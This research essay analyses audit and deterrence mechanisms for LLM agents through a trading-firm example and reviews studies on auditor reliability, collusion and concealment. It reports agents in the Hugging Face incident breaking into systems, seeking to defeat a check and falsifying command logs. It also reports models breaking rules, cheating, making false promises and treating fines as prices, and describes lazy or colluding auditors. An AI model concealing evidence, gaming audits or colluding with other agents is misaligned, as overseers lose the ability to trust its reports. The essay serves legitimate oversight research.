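In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) points out that people often cannot commit to taking bad options at random, and proposes joint scoring instead. Suppose a forecasting agent judges two trades, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%, and the firm funds whichever the agent rates higher. Under the Brier score, an honest agent scores 0.75 on average. If it instead rates the first trade at 20%, the firm funds the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the agent's average score rises to 0.8125.

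Hudson proposes having two forecasters judge both trades and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Neither forecaster then gains by steering the firm towards the predictable trade, because doing so raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that the firm can always fund the better trade under this rule if both forecasters know the true probabilities. The supporting experiments used only a toy environment.

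## Audits that make mistakes and auditors with their own interests

The deterrence condition assumed that every check gives the right answer and that every planned audit takes place. Both assumptions can fail when the auditor is an LLM or a person with incomplete records. A check can pass a false claim or fail a true one, and an auditor that decides when to audit may stop once it rarely finds false claims.

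### When a check can be wrong

Suppose an audit catches a misreport with probability *d* and wrongly fails an honest claim with probability *f*. Bańka and Chudziak assumed accurate checks in their trading experiment, and Das and colleagues list noisy verification as one of their model's open questions.

The overall detection probability is now *qd*, so lying stops paying when

*q* ≥ *V* / [*d*(*V* + *L*)].

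With a gain of 1, a penalty of 2 and *d* = 0.8, the lowest audit rate that deters misreporting rises from 0.33 to about 0.42.

An honest trader at 96 that fails an audit by mistake misses its gain and pays the penalty, so its average payoff is *V* − *qf*(*V* + *L*). If the false-alarm rate *f* is 0.05 and the audit rate *q* is at its minimum of 0.42, this payoff falls from 1 to about 0.94.

A heavier penalty allows fewer audits but does not reduce the honest trader's loss. At the minimum audit rate, that loss is *fV*/*d*, which does not depend on the penalty *L*.

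| Penalty | Lowest audit rate | Chance that an honest trade wrongly fails | Loss when it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.08% | 3 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.63% | 10 | 0.0625 |
| 99 | 0.0125 | 0.06% | 100 | 0.0625 |

Heavier fines only make the loss rarer and larger. This can matter a lot to the trader's operator, because a deposit of 5 covers a wrongful fine of 2 but not one of 9.

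The designer can reduce the average loss only by improving the check. One way that takes little extra work is to repeat every failed check and penalise the trader only if the second check also fails. If the two checks err independently, *d* falls to 0.64 and *f* to 0.0025. The lowest audit rate rises to 0.52, but the honest trader's loss drops from 0.0625 to about 0.004. The repeat is useless if both checks share a fault, such as using yesterday's prices.

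Checking more claims makes false alarms more common. If an audit checks four claims and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a true one, an honest proposal fails 19% of the time. A proposal with one false claim fails 83% of the time, so the honest trader's loss at the minimum rate rises to 0.22. Thorough audits therefore require very accurate checks.

The condition above compares lying with admitting to 108, which earns zero with or without an audit. Sometimes the honest alternative also has to pass the audit. For example, the trader might be able to find a compliant hedge with extra effort worth 0.5. That effort is worthwhile only if the audit fails false claims sufficiently more often than true ones, so the condition becomes *q*(*d* − *f*)(*V* + *L*) ≥ 0.5. The lowest audit rate that meets it is 0.22 when *f* = 0.05 and 0.42 when *f* = 0.4. If *f* equals *d*, the audit fails true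 and false claims equally often, and no penalty is large enough to deter lying.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version of this result and adds the possibility that the agent's own work goes wrong. If a trader that tries to comply fails one time in ten, and one that doesn't try complies by luck one time in ten, the benefit of trying shrinks by a fifth and the lowest audit rate rises from 0.22 to 0.28.

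### Evidence from many audits

As audits deter more lying, fewer of the audited claims are false, so a failed audit is weaker evidence of a lie. Suppose 5% of the audited claims are false. Out of 1,000 audits, 40 catch a lie and about 48 wrongly fail an honest claim, so more than half of the failures are false alarms. At an audit rate of 0.42, a firm that permanently excluded traders after one failed audit would lose an honest trader after 48 trades on average.

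A record of many audits is much more informative than a single audit. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to providers that sell access to an LLM. A provider could secretly run a cheaper model, use less precise arithmetic or bill for more tokens than the model produced. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and then demands a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model it advertised.

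Proofs take a lot of computation, so it matters how many the auditor needs. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats on 10% of requests, that an audit of a falsified response detects the cheating only 1% of the time, and that honest responses never fail. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. The chance that *N* audits all miss the cheating is 0.999^*N*, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 audits. This number of audits does not depend on how many requests the provider handles, so the added computation is negligible for a service that answers billions a day.

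The assumption of no false alarms matters because, if one honest response in a thousand failed, an honest provider would also have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 audits. Honest runs of an LLM differ slightly because graphics processors don't always round numbers the same way. Guo and colleagues therefore have the provider prove how far its calculations were from a full-precision reference, and they compare the pattern of these differences over many requests.

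*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that directly limits false accusations. The test is for catching providers that bill for extra tokens without changing the text. For example, a model might write "Morocco" as one token, but the provider could bill it as three ("Mor", "oc" and "co").

The test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each response, the auditor calculates *E*, the number of tokens billed minus an estimate of how many the model normally uses for that text, and multiplies the score by 1 + *λE*, where *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts to *E*. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero, so the score has no tendency to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor that accuses the provider only at 20 or more can therefore check the score after every response, for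 as long as it likes, without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5%. In Artola Velasco and colleagues' experiments, the test exposed dishonest providers within about 70 responses.

The same kind of score works for the trader. An honest trader fails 5% of its audits, while one that lies on a tenth of its trades fails 12.5%. The lying trader is therefore 2.5 times as likely to fail an audit and 0.92 times as likely to pass. The risk manager starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.92 after each pass, and excludes the trader if the score reaches 20. A trader that lies every time is excluded after about five audits, and one that lies on a tenth of its trades after about 80 on average. At most 5% of honest traders are ever excluded.

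This guarantee depends on knowing the false-alarm rate. If honest traders actually fail 10% of audits, their scores drift upwards and the firm eventually excludes nearly all of them. The risk manager should measure the rate on claims it knows to be true, and again whenever the check changes.

Three differences limit what carries over from providers to agents.

- A provider gains little from each falsified response, so it has to cheat often to profit. A trader might gain more from one lie about a huge trade than from a year of small ones. No running score can stop a trader that lies once, so the audit rate and penalty for that trade have to be enough to deter it.
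- A provider's auditor can pose as a customer. The risk manager can't disguise itself that way, because the trader starts the exchange, so it depends on a hidden draw.
- A score describes one policy, so it should return to 1 whenever the operator changes the model behind the trader.

Both methods also need access that the auditor may not have. The billing test uses the model's probabilities for each next token, which are public only for some models, and IMMACULATE needs a provider willing to produce proofs. The risk manager similarly needs a risk record that the trader does not control.

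### When the auditor decides whether to look

So far, the firm has fixed the audit rate. Now suppose a separate agent, the auditor, decides whether to check each claim. It earns 5 for catching a false claim, and each check costs it 1. The checks are accurate.

If the trader always told the truth, the auditor would lose 1 on every check and would stop checking. The trader would then gain by lying. But if the trader always lied, the auditor would check everything, and the trader would no longer gain by lying. So in the only equilibrium, the trader randomizes between lying and telling the truth, and the auditor randomizes between checking and not checking. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*.

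To find the equilibrium, let *h* be the share of honest claims. A check earns the auditor 5(1 − *h*) − 1 on average, which is zero when *h* = 0.8. If more than 80% of the claims are honest, the auditor prefers not to check, and if fewer are, it checks them all. The trader, for its part, is indifferent between lying and honesty when the audit rate is *V*/(*V* + *L*). In the formulas that Agarwal and colleagues give for an LLM that answers questions and another that audits it, these become

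*h* = (*K* − *c*) / (*K* + *w*) and *q* = *V* / (*V* + *L*),

where *K* is the auditor's reward for a catch, *c* the cost of a check and *w* any extra charge for checking an honest claim.

The trader's penalty does not appear in the formula for honesty, and the auditor's reward does not appear in the formula for the audit rate. The table uses *V* = 1, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.

| Trader's penalty | Auditor's reward for a catch | Audit rate | Honest claims |
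|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.33 | 95% |
| 9 | 20 | 0.10 | 95% |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 9 cuts audits by more than two-thirds but still leaves a fifth of the claims false. The higher penalty discourages lying at first, but the auditor then catches fewer lies and checks less often, which makes lying worthwhile again. To get more honest claims, the firm has to pay the auditor more for each catch or make checks cheaper. Charging the auditor for needless checks reduces honesty, from 80% to 67% with a charge of *w* = 1 and a reward of 5.

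A risk manager with the earlier approval threshold of 0.9 could not approve unaudited claims if only 80% of them were true. The auditor's reward would have to be at least ten times the cost of a check.

But a large reward can lead to too much auditing when checks can be wrong. If 5% of checks wrongly fail an honest claim and the auditor still collects its reward, a reward above 20 more than covers a check's cost of 1 even when nobody lies. The auditor then checks every claim. Lying stops, but each honest trade loses 0.15 on average at a penalty of 2, more than twice the 0.0625 it loses at the minimum audit rate.

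Agents that learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium. According to Agarwal and colleagues, even agents that start near it do not in general converge to it, so a firm may instead see honest periods in which auditing declines, followed by waves of lying. A long run of clean audits is therefore a poor reason to audit less.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues suggest changing the rewards during training so that the auditor still has an incentive to check as the other model improves. They tried this on programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test it predicted the program would fail or accepted the program.

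Over 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight reward tables for the two models, based on how well each had worked so far on separate problems. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with two fixed reward tables and with training the solver alone for the same number of steps. They call a wrong program a *hallucination* if the solver submitted it instead of declining.

| Training method | Share of all answers that were hallucinations |
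|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Changing rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards for correct or incorrect answers | 0.608 |
| Fixed rewards for each type of outcome | 0.598 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |

Agarwal and colleagues report the fall from 0.598 to 0.286 as a 52% reduction. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the rate was 0.840 with the simpler fixed table and 0.568 with changing rewards, a 32% reduction.

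Much of the improvement came from declining more often. On the second benchmark, the model trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with the simpler fixed reward table. It also scored worse than the original model on the researchers' own measure of value, which gives some credit for declining and heavily penalizes undetected errors. Each method had only one training run.

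A hallucination in this experiment is not necessarily a misreport either, because the solver may have expected its program to work. The experiment supports adjusting both agents' rewards together, but it did not test the theory's prediction that a larger penalty reduces auditing.

### Keeping the auditor at work

The simplest remedy is to take the decision away from the auditor. If the firm commits to auditing 42% of trades, the trader can no longer count on the auditor losing interest, and the deterrence condition applies again. With 100 trades a day and honest traders, the firm runs 42 audits a day, and their only result is about two false alarms. These audits seem pointless, and somebody will eventually propose cutting them to save money, so the rate should be set in a program that the auditor and its manager cannot change on their own.

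Publishing the secret key after trading, as described earlier, lets others verify that the firm kept to its commitment. This requires some extra logging and an outsider who repeats the draws. The check proves that the auditor opened the right cases, but not that it examined them.

An LLM auditor in particular may return a confident verdict after a careless reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case where this was a serious concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to read, often millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000, and were left unsure whether those agents had reported accurately.

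A firm can measure its auditor's accuracy by mixing *planted claims*, which it knows to be false, in with the real ones. If the auditor rejects 80 of 100 planted claims, *d* is probably between about 0.72 and 0.88. The firm should set its audit rate for the low end of that range, which gives 0.46 instead of the 0.42 for *d* = 0.8. It can measure *f* in the same way by planting claims it knows to be true.

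Planted claims can also make careful checking worthwhile for the auditor. Suppose each check takes one unit of effort, and 5% of the claims in the auditor's queue are plants. An auditor that passes everything unread misses all the plants, while a careful one catches 80% of them. For careful checking to be worth the effort, the penalty for each missed plant must be equivalent to at least 1/(0.05 × 0.8) = 25 units.

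Planted false claims solve the inspection game even if the auditor still chooses when to check. An auditor that earns 20 for each false claim it catches will check whenever more than 5% of claims are false. If slightly more than 5% of claims are planted, the auditor keeps checking even when every real claim is honest, so the traders are still deterred from lying. With a reward of 5, more than 20% of claims would have to be planted.

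The planted fake trades have to look real, or the auditor will check only those. Someone has to write them, and the system must stop them from going through. They also use up audits that could have covered real trades.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a related design, *hidden random review*, which uses real cases. A more reliable judge, such as a person, reviews every proposal that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the proposer nor the auditor knows which unflagged proposals will be reviewed until the flags are final. If the judge finds a false claim that the auditor let through, both agents lose. The auditor can then no longer protect a lying proposer, or save itself work, by never flagging anything.

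This check mainly takes the judge's time. Suppose the auditor flags 10 of 100 trades and the judge confirms that 8 of them contain false claims. The judge also reviews 9 of the 90 unflagged trades and finds one with a false claim. Because the judge reviewed only a tenth of the unflagged trades, that one miss counts as ten, and the estimate is 18 trades with false claims in 100. Using the share of reviewed trades with false claims, 9 of 19 or 47%, would overstate the rate because flagged trades were reviewed more often. With so few reviews, one more miss would raise the estimate from 18 to 28.

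### Several auditors

A majority vote of three auditors is more accurate than a single auditor if their errors are independent. If each auditor catches 80% of lies and wrongly fails 5% of honest claims, the majority catches about 90% of lies and wrongly fails about 0.7% of honest claims. The lowest audit rate falls to 0.37, and the honest trader's loss falls to about 0.008. But each audit takes three checks, so the firm runs 1.1 checks per trade instead of 0.42.

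If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the firm pays for three checks that together are no more accurate than one. In Kadaboina's pilot study, mixing models roughly halved the false alarms.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for checking the written reasoning of LLMs. The system splits the reasoning into small steps and assigns each step to programs, LLMs or people, depending on its difficulty. Each auditor submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote later, so no auditor can copy another's vote. A public ledger records the outcome. Huang and colleagues claim that the system gives correct results with up to 30% malicious auditors.

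Voting improves accuracy only slowly when the voters are weak. In one of the paper's examples, an honest human auditor errs on 30% of steps, and one in ten auditors is malicious and always votes wrongly. A single vote is then right 63% of the time. By the paper's formula, a majority of five is right 73% of the time, and it takes about 25 voters to reach 91%.

TRUST pays an auditor 6 for a correct vote and may fine it 8 for a wrong one. The chance of a fine for a wrong vote ranges from 20% for auditors with the best records to 50% for those with the worst. Even at 50%, an honest auditor that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per step, while one that always votes wrongly loses an average of 4.

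These payments deter sabotage but not laziness. If nine steps in ten are sound, an auditor that approves everything without reading is right 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 5, more than the honest auditor. Planted errors would help here too, because they make automatic approval wrong more often and supply known answers. Without known answers, the only check on a vote is whether the other auditors agreed with it, and lazy auditors who approve everything agree with one another.

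### When the proposer and the auditor cooperate

When an auditor finds that a trader's claim is false, the trader has a reason to bribe the auditor. The trader gains 1 if the auditor stays quiet and loses 2 if it reports the lie, so the trader would pay up to 3. If the penalty were 99, the trader would pay up to 100. Heavy fines therefore make corruption more profitable, and they also increase the loss from a false alarm.

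One way to prevent bribery is to pay enforcers enough for each catch that no bribe is worth taking, an idea Agarwal and colleagues trace to Becker and George Stigler's 1974 work. In the trading firm, the reward would have to be at least 3. But then the trader and auditor can profit by having the trader lie on purpose, the auditor report the lie, and the two share the reward. The table shows the pair's total gain from a trade at 108.

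| Reward for a catch | Auditor stays silent | Auditor reports a staged lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

No reward brings both columns to zero. A reward large enough to prevent bribes always exceeds the trader's penalty, and the difference is the pair's profit from staged lies.

The firm can do better by keeping the reward at or below the penalty and using hidden review to deter silence. If a judge reviews a share *ρ* of the trades that the auditor passed, and the auditor loses *M* for a miss, the pair gains nothing from silence when *ρ* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *L* + *M*). This is the same deterrence condition, with the pair treated as one agent. For *M* = 7, the judge has to review at least a tenth of those trades. A reward no larger than the penalty gives the auditor little reason to check by choice, so the firm should combine it with a committed audit rate.

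LLM agents that run on the same model or learn from a shared reward can end up protecting each other without bribes or an explicit agreement. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) analyses agents that witness an unsafe task and benefit if nobody reports it. If all *k* witnesses share one policy, the total penalty for silence has to cover *k* times the task's benefit before training reliably teaches them to report. With five witnesses and a benefit of 1, that total is 5. If each witness has its own policy, a total of 1 is enough, because one agent's report stops the task and removes the others' reason for silence. The study tested its predictions on small neural networks, not LLMs, but its advice is easy to follow. It recommends training the auditor separately from the proposer and giving each its own reward.

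Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how a designer can discipline several agents by asking what they believe about each other and linking their rewards so that they compete. Competing rewards work best when the agents cannot share what they earn. If a transfer only moves reward from the trader to the auditor, two agents with the same owner lose nothing overall.

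### When the proposer can hide the evidence

These calculations all treat *d* as fixed, but a proposer may be able to lower it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies agents that can conceal misconduct and alter records. In its model, stronger auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better hidden.

Suppose the trader can disguise a lie, with effort worth 0.3, so that an audit catches it only 20% of the time instead of 80%. With the usual gain of 1 and penalty of 2, an audit rate of 0.42 makes an undisguised lie worthless, but a disguised one is still worth 1 − 0.42 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.45. Disguising a lie is worth the effort only when the audit rate is above 0.17, so a firm that doubled its rate from 0.15 to 0.3 might lead the trader to start disguising its lies.

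| Chance that an audit catches a disguised lie | Penalty | Lowest audit rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | None, even with an audit of every trade |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 0.035 |
| 0 | Any | None |

The table is consistent with Gans and Holden's main result. Whoever trains an agent can set penalties far larger than anything the agent could pay, so rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence survives the attempt to hide it and that the agent cannot learn the outcome of the random audit draw in advance. If the agent can erase the evidence completely, no penalty helps. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, described earlier, rare heavy fines worked worse than theory would suggest, which is a reason for caution about relying on large penalties to make rare audits effective.

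Concealment also makes the audit results misleading. If a tenth of the claims are false, 8% of audits detect a lie when the trader doesn't disguise its lies and 2% when it does, ignoring false alarms. A fall from 8% to 2% could mean that the trader lies a quarter as often, or that it lies just as often but now disguises it. The firm can tell which only from evidence the trader can't alter, such as the losses on approved trades.

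Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face attack. The agents were supposed to find answer strings by exploiting particular security flaws, but many already had the strings by unauthorised means. The published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the strings, so they kept attacking other systems and looked for ways to defeat the check. Some found ways to falsify a log of their commands. OpenAI's grader did not perform the check. Expecting an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change consisted of attempts at concealment.

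Where an agent can erase evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or the violation less profitable. Logs that the agent cannot write to, such as the signer's log in PCM, make concealment harder, and giving the agent credit for stopping reduces what it gains from a violation. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* explains that an agent that earns credit only for finishing a task has little reason to stop when the task has no legitimate solution. If the worst outcome of breaking the rules is losing that credit, the agent is no worse off than if it had stopped.

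In the trading example, a trader that can pay 0.3 to erase all evidence gains 0.7 by lying. If the firm pays it slightly more than 0.7 for reporting 108 and withdrawing the trade, the trader does better by being honest, even without an audit. The firm then has to pay for every withdrawal and, as with rewards for confirmed reports, limit how many of these payments the trader can collect.

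## Testing the protocol with LLM agents

Bańka and Chudziak's experiment appears to be the only published test of the whole protocol on LLM agents. The trader and the risk manager both ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Each setting had 1,000 proposals, 200 for each of five random seeds.

### Borderline trades with and without claims

The main comparison used only borderline trades, all of them genuine hedges that complied with the limits but came within 8% of them. In one arm, the trader sent the four claims and up to 60 words of free text with each order, while in the other it sent only the order. The gain was 1, the penalty was 2, and an audit checked all four claims.

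With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline trades at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it audited everything. The table shows the two agents' joint welfare per proposal, after costs such as audits.

| Audit rate | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims | Gain from claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
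| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

The design made these large differences almost inevitable. The acceptance rule required the risk manager to reject borderline trades that arrived without claims, but the software had made every borderline trade compliant, so each rejection was a mistake. A risk manager that approved every order without reading it would have decided all these cases correctly. The comparison measures how much the firm loses by rejecting compliant trades that arrive without claims. It can't show whether claims help distinguish compliant trades from non-compliant ones.

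The audits contributed nothing to the recovery. Without any audits, claims already raised welfare by 1.40, which is 87% of the gain at full auditing. The gain grew with the audit rate only because welfare fell less with claims (by 0.10) than without them (by 0.31). Both declines are to be expected where there are no bad trades to stop.

Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that the structure of the claims, rather than the length of the explanation, produced the gains, since the free text averaged only 17 to 18 words. But the arm with claims also gave the risk manager more information. If the risk manager had been allowed to accept a sentence saying that the trade was a hedge within the limits, it might have approved just as many trades. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they had no arm with free text alone.

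### Stronger temptation and lighter audits

The remaining runs kept the audit rate at 0.3 and changed either the payoffs or the number of claims checked. Bad approvals are accepted trades that break a limit, given as a share of all accepted trades. In the table, *p* is the probability of detecting a trader that makes one false claim, and the threshold comes from the deterrence condition. The last three rows assume the standard gain and penalty.

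| Setting | *p* | Threshold | Failed audits | Bad approvals | Borderline trades approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Gain 2, penalty 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |
| One claim checked | 0.075 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Two claims checked | 0.15 | 0.33 | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| Four claims checked | 0.30 | 0.33 | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

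Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low rates of bad approval as deterrence. But according to the threshold, only one of the six settings would have deterred a payoff-maximizing trader. In the other five, the trader would have lied about every trade over the limit, and at least 70% of those lies would have succeeded. If at least 50 of the 1,000 proposals had been over the limit, the risk manager would have approved at least 35 bad trades, but it actually approved about four in the setting with the strongest temptation.

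### Why so few bad trades got through

If the first row's 20% is a share of audits, about 60 of 300 audits failed. The risk manager chose its audits at random, so about 140 of the 700 unaudited proposals should have the same faults. If those faults had been false claims that hid a breach, the firm would have approved about 140 bad trades, but it approved about two.

The failures did not come mainly from borderline trades either. When the risk manager audited every proposal at the same payoffs, it still approved more than 96% of these trades, so fewer than 4% can have failed. At least a sixth of the proposals in the first row must therefore have been something other than borderline trades.

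Many of the failed audits probably involved trades over the limit that the trader truthfully reported as such. Bańka and Chudziak say an audit fails if a checked claim violates a constraint, so an honest "no" when asked whether a trade is within the limit would also fail. Without an audit, the acceptance rule would reject the same trade based on its stated claims. This would explain both the frequent failures and the rare bad approvals, though the published tables aren't enough to confirm it. If this explanation is right, the failure rate measures how often trades broke the rules rather than how often traders lied.

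On that reading, the acceptance rule accounts for much of the result, because it rejected both blanks and honest admissions. But the rule can't stop a false "yes", so the trader must also have been honest most of the time. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a tempted trader makes narrower or more cautious claims. That is hard with these four claims, since two are yes-or-no answers and one is a choice between "hedge" and "speculate". More caution should also lead to fewer approvals, but borderline approvals rose from 97% to 99% under temptation.

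The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 usually answered such questions truthfully whatever the payoffs were. The unaudited runs fit this explanation, since Bańka and Chudziak report bad approvals below 1% there too, although nobody could have caught a lie. That result is not evidence of deterrence. Either the trader was honest about trades over the limit without any threat, or those runs included no such trades and it had nothing to lie about. As Shi and colleagues note in their study of promises, a game without strategic opportunities cannot produce strategic lies.

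The rate of bad approvals is also hard to interpret because neither results table gives the number of trades over the limit. Two bad approvals would be a failure rate of 1% if the trader had 200 such trades and 20% if it had 10.

### Results that do not fit together

Several other results make it harder to rely on the small differences between settings.

- *No failures with one check.* An audit of two randomly chosen claims can fail at most twice as often as an audit of one, as long as the trader behaves the same way. If 22% of audits with two checks failed, at least 11% should have failed with one check, or about 33 of 300. The table reports none. Perhaps the program always picked a claim that could not fail, or perhaps the failures came from comparing two claims with each other.
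- *Different results for the same setting.* The first and last rows of the table appear to describe identical runs, with a gain of 1, a penalty of 2 and four claims checked. Yet the bad approvals differ by a factor of five, or about two compared with ten. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25. The whole range across the three incentive settings, from zero to about four, is smaller than this gap.
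- *A claim without figures.* In their discussion, Bańka and Chudziak write that the runs with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1 showed more deception when nobody audited. But those runs all used an audit rate of 0.3, and the unaudited runs in the welfare table used the standard payoffs. No reported figure covers the combination.
- *An overstated limit.* The text puts bad approvals strictly below 1% in all tested configurations, while the table lists 1.2% with two checks and 1.0% with four.

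Bańka and Chudziak say their code repository contains the exact prompts, seeds and evaluation code. Rerunning the experiments and logging every claim should show what the failed audits found and how many trades were over the limit.

### What other models do when a penalty is possible

No replication on newer models appears to have been published by early October 2026. The closest test is in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, where Qwen and DeepSeek models followed an audit rule's payoffs mainly when the prompt listed those payoffs. That test has no second agent whose approval the model could win by lying. Other experiments with penalties can help judge whether GPT-4.1's apparent honesty is likely to carry over to newer models.

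In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents divide tokens between themselves and a shared pool. The pool returned 0.32 tokens to the giver for each token contributed, so an agent earned the most by giving nothing. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, gave something in 99.7% of cases when no one could punish it, although it kept about half of its tokens. A model that gives without the threat of punishment would look well deterred under any audit policy.

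The study also reports that Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of cases by itself and in all cases once a manager could punish it. But the agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and talking alone had already raised Grok's rate to 95%, so the threat of punishment added little. With a manager, Qwen Plus cooperated in 56% to 76% of cases, compared with 62% with talk alone, and 13% to 33% of its promises were still false.

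*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a similar insensitivity in LLM agents. When punishment became available in a contribution game, people gave about twelve tokens more in the final round, while the LLM agents gave between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less.

Some models do respond to a fine, but not always in the intended direction. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A state regulation required a certified supplier, and ignoring it saved 2,400 dollars. The prompt mentioned either no fine or one of three:

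- 2,400 dollars, with an audit "unlikely"
- 4,800 dollars, with an audit "possible"
- 7,200 dollars, with an audit "likely".

If a company keeps its saving even when fined, breaking the rule stops being profitable only when the chance of an audit reaches 100%, 50% and 33%, respectively.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. It complied 34% of the time with the small fine and always with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Both models seem to have treated the fine as a price, as some parents did in a well-known study of daycare centres that began charging for late pickups. Five of the twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, always complied with or without the small fine.

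That habit also broke down when the prompt described the regulation in neutral words and the user mentioned an urgent deadline. Compliance under the small fine fell to 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and to 9% or less for every other model. The agents mostly broke the rule openly, mentioning it in 96% of violations. An agent that breaks a rule openly may still be unwilling to lie about it, so these results are better evidence of how models respond to fines than of whether they would misreport.

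A designer also cannot find out how agents will behave by asking them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI models, the models' answers to hypothetical questions did not predict their behavior. A cue in the instructions, meant to act like a guardian's presence, cut Kimi K3's cheating from 95% to 43% but had no effect on the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

GPT-4.1's results may therefore reflect the behavior of one model under one set of prompts. A test of the protocol has to include traders that lie when they benefit from lying.

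### A test that separates the explanations

The design below keeps the trading example and uses illustrative numbers. The software draws each trade's true risk uniformly from 92 to 108, so half of the trades comply with the limit of 100. The trader sees the exact figure, while the risk manager learns from the order only that the risk is in this range. The trader earns 1 if a trade is approved, whether or not it complies, and 0 for honestly reporting a breach.

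Each arm in the next table changes one thing from the arm above it.

| Arm | What the trader sends | How the risk manager decides | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | The order | Own judgement | – |
| Free text | The order and an explanation covering the same facts as the claims | Own judgement | Extra information |
| Unchecked claims | The order and the claims | Own judgement | The fixed format |
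| Acceptance rule | The order and the claims | Conservative acceptance | The rule |
| Audits without a penalty | The order and the claims | Conservative acceptance with audits | Catching false claims |
| Audits with a penalty | The order and the claims | Conservative acceptance with audits | Deterring false claims |

An audit can stop a bad trade by catching a lie or by deterring it. To separate the two effects, the experimenter should record the trader's claims before the audit draw. If false claims are as common with a penalty as without one, the penalty is not deterring lies, even if few bad trades get through.

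### Traders that pursue the payoff

Each arm needs several kinds of trader. One has ordinary instructions, as in Bańka and Chudziak's test. Another is told to maximize its payoff and given a list of the expected payoffs of true and false claims. A simple program that always submits the claim with the highest expected payoff is also useful for checking that the software assigns payoffs as the experimenter intended.

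The hardest test of the protocol would use a trader that a developer has trained on the payoff. The developer could train some copies without audits until they lie routinely, then announce audits to test whether the threat changes their behavior. Other copies could train under audits from the start, to test whether penalties incurred during training work better than a stated threat. It would be sensible to try both with very small neural networks, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their solver and auditor, before paying to train an LLM.

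If even the payoff-maximizing traders don't lie when nobody audits, the experiment can't measure deterrence, and the experimenter should change the prompts or the training before continuing.

### Audit rates on both sides of the threshold

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, a lie has a positive expected value only if the audit rate is below one third. A lie is worth +0.4 on average at an audit rate of 0.2, and −0.35 at a rate of 0.45. If every check is accurate and covers all the claims, the possible explanations predict different shares of false claims about breaches.

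| Explanation | Prompt mentions no audits or penalties | Audit rate 0.2 | Audit rate 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader calculates its payoff | High | High | Low |
| The trader is honest by habit | Low | Low | Low |
| The trader treats the penalty as a price | Low | High | Low |
| Any mention of audits deters the trader | High | Low | Low |

Bańka and Chudziak varied the payoffs at only one audit rate, so they could not tell these patterns apart. The column that doesn't mention audits is essential, because comparing only the other two columns would make Gemini 3 Flash's reaction to a small fine look like ordinary deterrence.

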